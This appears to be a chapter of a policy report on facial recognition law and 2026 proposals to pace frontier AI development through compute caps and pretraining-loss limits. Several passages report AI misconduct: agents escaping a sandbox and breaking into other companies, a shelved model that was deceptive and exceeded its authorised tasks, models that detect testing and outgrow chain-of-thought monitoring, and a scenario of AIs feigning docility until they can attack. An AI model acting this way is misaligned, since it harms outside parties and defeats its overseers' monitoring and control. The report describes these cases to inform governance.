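NIST, the US government's standards agency, tests how often such a search misses a person who is in the database and how often it returns a match for someone who isn't (NIST, 2021). In the 2024 results, software from the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% at a setting that produced a false match in one search in a thousand, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

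Suppose police achieved those rates while scanning 100,000 passers-by, 50 of whom were on a list of wanted people. They would probably spot all 50, but they would also get about 100 false alarms, so two in three alerts would be wrong. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more wanted people. Better software would reduce these errors, but somebody would still have to choose how to balance them.

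Street cameras also take worse pictures than passport offices do. In 2018 NIST found that the best algorithm could search 12 million people with an error rate below 0.2% when the portraits were good. But in at least 10% of images, aging or poor quality meant that a person had to judge whether a match was real. Accuracy has improved since then. Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* reports that the French company Idemia made over 40% fewer errors in NIST's border-crossing test than it had with its 2025 entry.

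### China: limits on businesses, few on the police

China has detailed rules on facial recognition, and some are stricter than those in most of the United States. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) took effect that June. Under these rules, a business can't make a face scan the only way for people to prove their identity if another method would work. It must normally keep face data on the device that collected it, and must register with the authorities once it has stored the faces of 100,000 people. Nobody may install facial recognition equipment in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets.

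Chinese courts had already begun to protect customers. In 2019 the law professor Guo Bing sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that had started to require face scans from annual pass holders. The courts ordered the park to compensate him and delete his data.

The 2025 measures don't apply to research or to training algorithms, so companies can develop the technology freely. The government also relaxed the rules after its first draft in 2023, partly to avoid restricting the technology too much, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *China* (2025).

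The police face much weaker limits. Anyone who installs facial recognition cameras in a public place must put up signs, and the cameras must be necessary for public security. A shop may struggle to meet the security condition, but the police can meet it easily. The measures, which the police's own ministry issued jointly with the internet regulator, don't restrict police searches to particular crimes or require a judge to approve them.

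In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues counted 28,023 contracts between Chinese facial recognition companies and police and other public security agencies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province.

### What unrest did to the technology

Beraja and colleagues studied whether these purchases helped the government keep control and whether they helped the companies innovate. They matched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that news sources reported between 2014 and 2020. They compared China's prefectures, administrative areas that usually contain a city and its surroundings, in each quarter.

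A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for AI, so a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore also used the weather, because a thunderstorm can affect whether a protest happens, but only if people were thinking of protesting. They predicted local unrest from the weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, then checked whether the predicted unrest also led to AI purchases.

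Police buy AI where they expect unrest, which makes it hard to measure the effect of AI on later unrest. "AI-tocracy" therefore compares prefectures when the weather favored unrest, to see if there was less unrest where police already had more AI.

| What changed | What followed |
|---|---|
| Unrest rose by one standard deviation | Police AI contracts rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or 0.35–0.38 using the weather method |
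| Police had one standard deviation more AI | Weather that favored unrest had about a quarter less effect |
| Police had one standard deviation more AI and cameras combined | The same weather had at least half less effect |
| A company won its first police contract after local unrest | It produced about 10 more software products over two years, an increase of 49% |

About five of those ten products were for commercial customers. Companies that won these police contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that, after similar unrest, won their first contract from another public body, such as a hospital or school. Beraja and colleagues think this is partly because police contracts give companies income and huge collections of face images. Software trained on those images can then be used in shops as well as police stations.

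Two comparisons support the claim that the AI itself reduced unrest. AI bought by other public bodies had no clear effect, so the result probably isn't due to modern local governments being more capable in general. Cameras without facial recognition didn't reduce unrest either. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later and put a larger share of new hires in desk jobs, which suggests they used the AI.

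The size of the effect is much less certain. In the simplest version of the analysis, the standard error is about half the estimate, so the true reduction in the weather's effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about 50%. The larger figure for purchases is also uncertain, because the weather method divides the data at random. Across 100 random divisions, the typical result was 0.24, much closer to the simple comparison than to the 0.38 in the main results.

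The data have other limits. News sources may miss unrest that officials want to hide, though the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of events. Beraja and colleagues inferred a political motive from the timing of a contract, since no police department states one. They counted software products, most of which were small improvements, and the program that sorted products by customer was right only 72% of the time. They also could not tell whether growth in facial recognition drew talent away from other fields.

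Even so, the study suggests that institutions can shape which technology gets developed, as well as how it is used. Police demand helped fund China's facial recognition industry, whose companies held the top four places in a NIST accuracy ranking that Beraja and colleagues cite. A government that wants to watch its citizens gets better tools for doing so, and some of those tools then reach other countries. This could lead to AI-Dystopia without any further breakthrough, although Beraja and colleagues don't consider it inevitable. An autocracy can also scare off inventors by threatening to seize their companies.

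### Europe's ban and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using real-time facial recognition to identify people in public places, with some exceptions. As an example of a banned use, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur describes police putting mobile cameras in a shopping mall to look for wanted people (*Prohibited practices*).

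The exceptions are substantial. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction or trafficking, according to an online guide to the law by INNOQ, a software company. They may also act on "a specific, substantial and imminent threat" to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, in the wording of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. They may look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and police then normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority.

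The ban covers only police use, so a company can still sell a real-time system in Europe, as WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) points out. The ban also doesn't apply if officers record a crowd and search the footage later. The Act treats such searches as high-risk, which means they are legal but come with duties such as record keeping and human oversight.

For businesses, Europe's general data protection law matters more. It treats face data used to identify people as especially sensitive, so a company usually needs a person's explicit consent. The AI Act adds a ban on building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. The American company Clearview AI built its database this way, from billions of photographs, and sells searches to police. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million. The company replied that it had no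 business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

Enforcement of the AI Act has been weaker still. About a year after its bans began to apply, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In many countries, several agencies share responsibility for enforcement.

In March 2025, soon after the ban took effect, Hungary's parliament outlawed Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify and fine participants. Critics said this broke the AI Act, but the government could argue that comparing photographs afterwards isn't a real-time search. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police then said they would not fine them, although Hungarian law allowed it.

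### A law that changed before it fully applied

The EU amended the AI Act before many of its main duties had begun. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now begin on August 2, 2028.

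Lawmakers said they delayed these duties because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would check compliance. One of the postponed duties requires police to seek approval when they search recorded footage for a particular suspect. For now, any such requirement has to come from other laws.

The delay may last longer for some products. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can generally keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. A supplier with an old face-matching system therefore has a reason not to redesign it.

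The same amendment made the law stricter in banning AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, often called nudification apps, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

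This ban is broader than the one on police cameras because it covers sale as well as use. It can also apply to a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make it produce such pictures and its provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The European Union still lets providers develop the technical ability to generate images, including realistic human bodies, but they have to filter requests, train models to refuse, and respond to reports of misuse.

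European lawmakers thus gave companies 16 more months to meet one set of duties and a little over four months to comply with a new ban. Both changes concerned capabilities that already existed. A forecast based on the 2024 version of the AI Act would have been wrong about both.

### Britain expands while American cities reverse themselves

British police use facial recognition much like the German regulator's example of a banned use. They park vans with live cameras on busy streets and compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. No British statute specifically covers the technology, so police rely on their general powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law.

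In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces. The cameras produced 2,077 alerts, ten of which were false, and police made 962 arrests. That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces. A list of thousands of people gives fewer chances for a false match than a database of millions, and police can set a strict threshold for a match. These figures don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. Eight of the ten people wrongly identified were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, but the disparity gives people reason to keep debating it.

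In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used facial recognition cameras unlawfully, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The ruling forced the police to tighten their rules, and they later started using the cameras again. In January 2026, soon after it began consulting on a dedicated law, the British government announced that it would increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

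The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition, so cities and states have both restricted and permitted it. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using it, and several other cities followed. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval, then allowed it again a year later. The new law made a technical measurement a legal condition by requiring an algorithm to score at least 98% in a NIST evaluation.

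New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, when murders were rising, the city partly lifted the ban so officers could look for suspects in violent crimes. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the city's police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network for about two years, despite the remaining limits. The newspaper had also found that police in San Francisco and Austin got around local bans by asking neighboring forces to run searches for them.

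American rules for businesses are just as uneven. Since 2008, companies in Illinois have needed written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and people can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. The Illinois law exempts government agencies, so, like China's measures, it restrains businesses much more than the police.

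### Law, enforcement or politics

Illinois provides some of the clearest evidence that a law can change behavior by itself. Google's Nest home cameras can learn to recognize familiar visitors, but Google has not offered that feature in Illinois. People in neighboring Indiana buy the same cameras, and the relevant difference between the states is the law. The Illinois law works because any customer can enforce it by suing, so Google could face damages of $1,000 multiplied by its number of users there, even if regulators had other priorities.

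The bans on American police had no such mechanism. When officers asked another force for a search, the person in the photograph usually had no way of knowing. The bans probably still reduce the number of searches, since asking another force takes more effort than using your own software. But the wording of a ban is a poor guide to how often police use the technology.

Politics explains more of the difference in police use than law does. China's national rules were broadly the same across prefectures, yet police bought more AI after unrest. The contrast between Britain and Germany also began before the EU's AI Act. South Wales Police used live cameras in 2017, when Britain was still in the EU and had data protection law similar to Germany's. Germany tried them at a Berlin railway station that year, but in early 2020 its interior minister dropped a plan to let federal police use them more widely.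 Even without the Act, police in London would probably still scan more faces than police in Berlin.

Even if the Act only reflected Germany's reluctance to use facial recognition in 2024, it could matter a great deal after a terrorist attack or a change of government. A German government that wanted cameras like London's would have to pass a national law, stay within the Act's exceptions and get approval for searches, or else persuade the other member states to change the Act. British ministers could expand police use by announcing and funding it.

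Comparing a few countries can't show exactly how much law, enforcement and politics each matter, because politicians write the laws and fund their enforcement. A better test would follow places with similar politics after one of them changed its rules for a reason unrelated to politics, such as a court ruling. The South Wales case comes close, because judges stopped one force's practice without any change in what voters or ministers wanted. Police later returned to the cameras under tighter rules, which lasted longer than the pause.

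## The 2026 attempts to set the pace of AI development

Laws on facial recognition govern how people use a capability that already exists. In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for a way to control when new capabilities arrive, which they called pacing. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI and drafts policy, uses the word for any deliberate step that delays when developers reach a given level of capability (Lifland, 2026, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). If governments or companies can do this, the timing of advanced AI is partly a choice, even if its eventual arrival isn't.

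### The letter and the September essay

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts several disclosures that made the subject urgent in the spring and summer. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and it became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies.

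A week later, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures at first (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

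In their open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's own statement was just as cautious, and said the company expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

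The prisoner's dilemma, cited in the Axios headline, is the usual explanation for why people who build AI would ask a government to help them build it more slowly. Each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas described the same problem for companies replacing their workers, and there too it took an outside rule to change the incentives.

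Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a fuller plan in September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He restated its three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would then govern the pace of AI together. Finally, the United States would seek safety agreements with China while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

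### A shelved model and a voluntary accord

On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

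Shelving the model was a sacrifice in a competitive market, but it was a decision about a product. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps six weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. The decision did not require the company to stop research or the use of what it had learned from the shelved model.

The next day, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord takes its name from an order Trump had also signed, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) says the accord is voluntary and covers companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord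 on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits that Congress could later write into law.

A moral obligation doesn't give regulators the power to fine a company, or give customers a right to sue like the one in Illinois's law on face scans. The administration had deliberately chosen a different approach. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

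The government had set up another voluntary arrangement before the accord. An executive order of June 2 had led to a framework under which federal officials review the most advanced models. On September 9, a coalition of advocates organized by ARI (2026) complained to Trump that the framework was still secret. Without access to its terms, outsiders can't check whether companies are following them.

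### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei wrote that voluntary steps were no longer enough and outlined a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same.

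He rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build AI safely if they take enough care. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. This doesn't quite contradict Anthropic's call in June for a way to pause, since a company can want the ability to pause without wanting to use it.

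In the essay, Amodei also objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on what developers and societies choose. He offers an economic mechanism to counter the one that makes companies race. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

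That may work for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. It's much less likely to persuade a rival to give up six months of progress, and the evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues more harshly that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier, pulls others toward superintelligence as well as toward its safety standards. Anyone who thinks even those standards are far too low, as Mowshowitz does, has reason to reject that trade-off.

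Mowshowitz does agree with Amodei about how the law should relate to other laws. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Both provisions would let others act if the federal rules proved weak.

### The talks between the United States and China

Governments have at least begun on the third part of Amodei's September plan, which concerns China. During a state visit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After discussing AI again with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine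 Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

A hotline could prevent an accident from becoming a crisis, and human control of weapons matters however fast AI develops, but neither would delay new models.

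| Step | Who made the commitment | What it requires | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody; employees made a request | Nothing | No |
| White House Accord | Six AI companies | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | No, unless Congress acts |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Access for outside experts | No |
| Amodei's five principles | Nobody, though Anthropic has taken first steps | Nothing until Congress passes a law | Not yet |
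| US–China talks | Two governments | Dialogue and an incident channel | No |

### Limits on pretraining loss

Anyone who wants to limit the pace of AI has to measure it. On November 22, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, as the measure. Developers would agree on a level of loss and commit not to go below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. They would then agree on the next level.

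One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which developers might have to find before going past the first limit. Developers now search a model's chain of thought for signs of deception or forbidden plans, but Pachocki expects this kind of check to become less reliable as models improve. He also expects models to notice more often that someone is testing them.

He expects major new abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data, though he doesn't know what they will be. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.69 means the model predicts as well as if it gave every correct token a 50% chance. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a reasonable place to stop and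 assess what models can do, but nobody can say that a model with a loss of 0.71 is safe.

There isn't much time to negotiate an agreement on the pace of AI development. OpenAI released results for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the earlier rate and less than seven weeks at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden change may be an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

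Companies would also have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. A company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens would report a loss of 0.70 per token, while one that splits it into 1,250 would report 0.56 and seem to have gone far past the limit. Barak and others who defended OpenAI's proposal replied that this is easy to adjust for. They are right, because companies can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. Differences in training data are harder to adjust for, since a model trained on more code will predict code better.

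Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thought a company could also easily cheat by making its model's loss worse while barely affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that a company could do this deliberately, but thought most other measures would be even easier to manipulate.

### What loss misses

Pretraining is only the first stage of training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz saw little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go noticeably below GPT-4's loss, the agreement would have had almost no effect on OpenAI until the end of 2025, and models would still have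 learned to reason.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He studied models whose parameters anyone can download, and compared their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. At a fixed loss, scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best of these models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to them, because companies that couldn't lower their loss would put more money and talent into other improvements.

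Kaplan made the same point in Anthropic's reply on December 4. He welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the wait to invent better training methods, so a model trained after the limit was lifted would be much stronger than one trained before.

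Kaplan wants measures that help prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Loss doesn't directly measure this, because a company could reach a loss of 0.70 with thousands of human researchers or with almost none. He therefore presented ECI scores, which capture some of what reinforcement learning adds, beside Anthropic's loss curve, and he treats loss as only one part of a complete system. Lorica suggests watching how much of the work of developing new models AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Those would be closer to Kaplan's purpose than any test score, but they are much harder to express as a single number that five competing companies would accept.

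### A cap on research compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, propose limiting the inputs to AI research rather than the resulting models. Companies would first disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. The companies would then move compute from improving AI to other uses.

The first part works like a set of financial accounts. A company logs every job on its chips, with the type of work, the person or customer responsible, the kind of chip and the hours used. It converts different chips into a common unit. People and AI systems then sort the jobs by whether the work could make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about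 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as harmless.

Their example shows a company before and after it slows down.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research and training that improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
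| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total that counts towards the cap** | **66%** | **20%** |

Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They call the estimate rough, but a simple check gives a similar answer. A fall from 66% to 15% leaves a company with 23% of its former research compute. In Tadepalli's formula for software progress, speed is proportional to compute^0.45 if research labor is unchanged. Progress would therefore run at about half speed (0.23^0.45 ≈ 0.51), and an event one year away would instead be almost two years away. The true effect might be larger, because AI systems do some of the research labor and the compute they run on counts towards the cap.

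The cap might also become less effective over time, since it limits research to a share of a company's compute and not a fixed amount. A company that once used 66% of its compute for research would have the same amount available under a 15% cap after its total compute grew to 4.4 times the original. If its compute tripled every year, that would take about 16 months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or limit research to a fixed number of chips.

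Limiting research compute avoids the problem Kaplan raised about waiting time, which Lifland calls a software overhang. If a rule delays only large training runs, researchers keep finding better methods, and the first run after the delay produces a sudden jump. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, each chip could do the work of six by the end of a one-year training ban. A cap on research compute also slows the search for better methods. Kaplan's description of compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for research gives this approach some support.

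### Definitions, loopholes and auditors

Most disputes under a cap would be about what counts as capability research. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful to the company's own researchers. Larsen and Dean count any work with a capability benefit, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one so that companies can still use compute for safety and for customers, but in doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss research that speeds AI up. Safety researchers might then have to compete for a scarce allowance to run some of their best projects.

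A company could cheat at every step. It could run experiments on chips the auditors don't know about, rent chips elsewhere, or have another company's AI do the research. Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, so auditors couldn't check those conversations for research disguised as customer use. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could defeat their basic method, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, and the cap would still remove most of the original 66%.

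Frequent reports also help with the prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down only if its rivals do must be able to see when they speed up again. With reports every two weeks, a rival that openly broke the agreement would gain about two weeks before the others could respond. If it hid the violation, it could use only the compute it managed to conceal.

Other rules need similar accounts. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out four options for the United States, most of which depend on auditors.

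| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to serving customers | Stops safety research as well |
| Minimum shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety work | Leaves only 5% for everything else, so the shares need regular adjustment |
| Older models for research | Companies develop AI only with models at least nine months old | Auditors must know which model did which work |
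| Maximum risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Depends on judgement about a risk nobody can measure well |

Requiring companies to publish their safety work is a clever way around the problem of defining safety research, because a company has little reason to give a valuable discovery that label if its rivals can then read it. The risk limit is less attractive than it looks, because a 1% chance of catastrophe every month comes to about 11% over a year, more than most people would accept from any other industry.

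Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose some form of pacing today with hardly any preparation. That is probably true of a pause, the crudest version. But they had spent less than a week on the proposals and said none was as polished as their plan for an international agreement.

### Whether one country can slow down alone

Competition with China is the objection politicians are most likely to raise. It also follows most directly from the argument of Barnett and colleagues, since a rival that kept going would gain the advantage.

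Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have less to copy. Some Chinese progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, and some could come from stolen algorithms or models. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and halve their speed. Chinese companies would catch up in 16 months if they kept their current speed, but in 32 months if they slowed to three-quarters of it.

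The strength of this reply depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work, which nobody outside China can measure well. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, and Anthropic has called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", as quoted by Willison. These measures could lengthen the American lead while American companies use some of it up by slowing down. They might also make China less willing to sign an agreement, especially if its leaders conclude that the United States wants to slow down only once it is sure of winning.

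Stein-Perlman raised a related danger of limiting only the models. American researchers would keep developing better methods that they weren't allowed to use, and if China stole those methods, the United States would probably abandon its limits at once. This is another reason to slow the research itself. But proposals that cover only one country can't work for long if the other makes most of its own discoveries. The two countries would then need an agreement.

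### What a year is worth

Delaying advanced AI also harms people. If the delay postpones a cure for a disease by a year, people who could have been saved will die that year. The founders of Mechanize base their case for speed on benefits like earlier cures, and Amodei cites AI's value to medicine and poor countries as one reason not to pause.

Larsen and Dean's plan would reduce this loss but not eliminate it. The share of a company's compute used to serve customers would rise from about a fifth to about half, so doctors and scientists would get more use out of existing models. But they would wait longer for better ones. Whether that's a good trade depends on how dangerous the better models are.

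A delay also does little good if nobody uses it. Larsen and Dean admit that a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. Researchers could work on monitoring in the meantime, and would have more compute for it, since the share for other research rises from 4% to 11% in the example. But Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that resuming was safe, even if it was.

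If he is right, a limit that lasts until AI is demonstrably safe would become an indefinite pause, which the companies reject. Pachocki's kind of milestone is easier to reach because developers could complete a new monitoring method without proving that it catches everything. It gives companies a realistic way forward but provides a weaker guarantee of safety. Someone other than the companies would have to decide when they had met the milestone, because otherwise they would declare it met in time to release their next model.

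### What has changed so far

By early December 2026, the attempts to set the pace of AI development had produced one shelved release, one voluntary accord, outside evaluators at Anthropic and a useful exchange of private data. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. No US law limited how fast a company could develop AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which is why Dean and Larsen suggest putting compute disclosures there first. However, a company can comply with the law while developing AI at any speed.

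The data, however, suggest that AI development did not slow. OpenAI's loss fell seven times as fast in the months of the letter, the essays and the accord as it had in earlier years, and its published figures include an internal model that is already ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The campaign did not necessarily fail, since most of its supporters asked only for preparations. Disclosing loss also let competitors see where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. So far, the companies have changed when they release models and what they publish more than how fast they develop AI.

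A slowdown alone wouldn't prove that pace is a choice. Progress might slow because chips ran short, investors lost patience or reinforcement learning stopped producing gains, and a company could then describe its difficulties as caution. Better evidence would be audited accounts showing that a company had the chips and money for more research but used them for something else, while its measured progress slowed. The case would be stronger if companies outside the agreement kept improving at the old rate, because a shortage would probably have affected them too.

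If one company did this for a few months, it would show only that a leader can spare part of its lead. Barnett and colleagues could easily accept that, since they allow for delays. They would have more trouble explaining a cap that several rivals kept for two or three years, including at least one time when breaking it would have brought a large advantage. If the companies then met an agreed milestone, lifted the cap and sped up again within weeks, it would be hard to argue that anything except the agreement had held them back.

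## Whether the world can move from one scenario to another

A cap on AI research would change when powerful systems arrive. Aaronson and Barak made the larger claim that humanity could move from one scenario to another, but they hardly discussed how.

### Changes in the world and changes in forecasts

A scenario can seem more likely because the world has changed or because people have learned more about it. In Impagliazzo's case, only people's knowledge can change. When AI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026, Aaronson became slightly less confident that P ≠ NP, but the refutation didn't change how hard any problem was.

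With AI, the world itself can change, as well as our knowledge of it, and it's easy to confuse the two. Aaronson and Barak describe a Paperclipalypse in which hostile AIs pretend to be docile tools until they can attack. People there would think Futurama had turned into Paperclipalypse overnight, although the AIs' goals had been the same for years.

Forecasting sites record how opinions change. Metaculus has a question on which scenario will have come about by 2050. Manifold, where people bet play money, runs a market on the same question for 2150, titled *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*

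| Scenario | Metaculus, July 2025 | Metaculus, October 2025 | Manifold, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurama | 27.1% | 29.9% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 26.3% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20.0% | 18.3% | 38% |
| AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together | 28.3% | 25.5% | 17% |

In July, Metaculus forecasters gave AI-Fizzle 11.8% and Paperclipalypse 16.5%. Their forecast for Futurama rose by 2.8 points over the next three months, but the number of forecasters also rose from 230 to 245, so newcomers may account for some of the change. All these figures predate the AI proofs of 2026.

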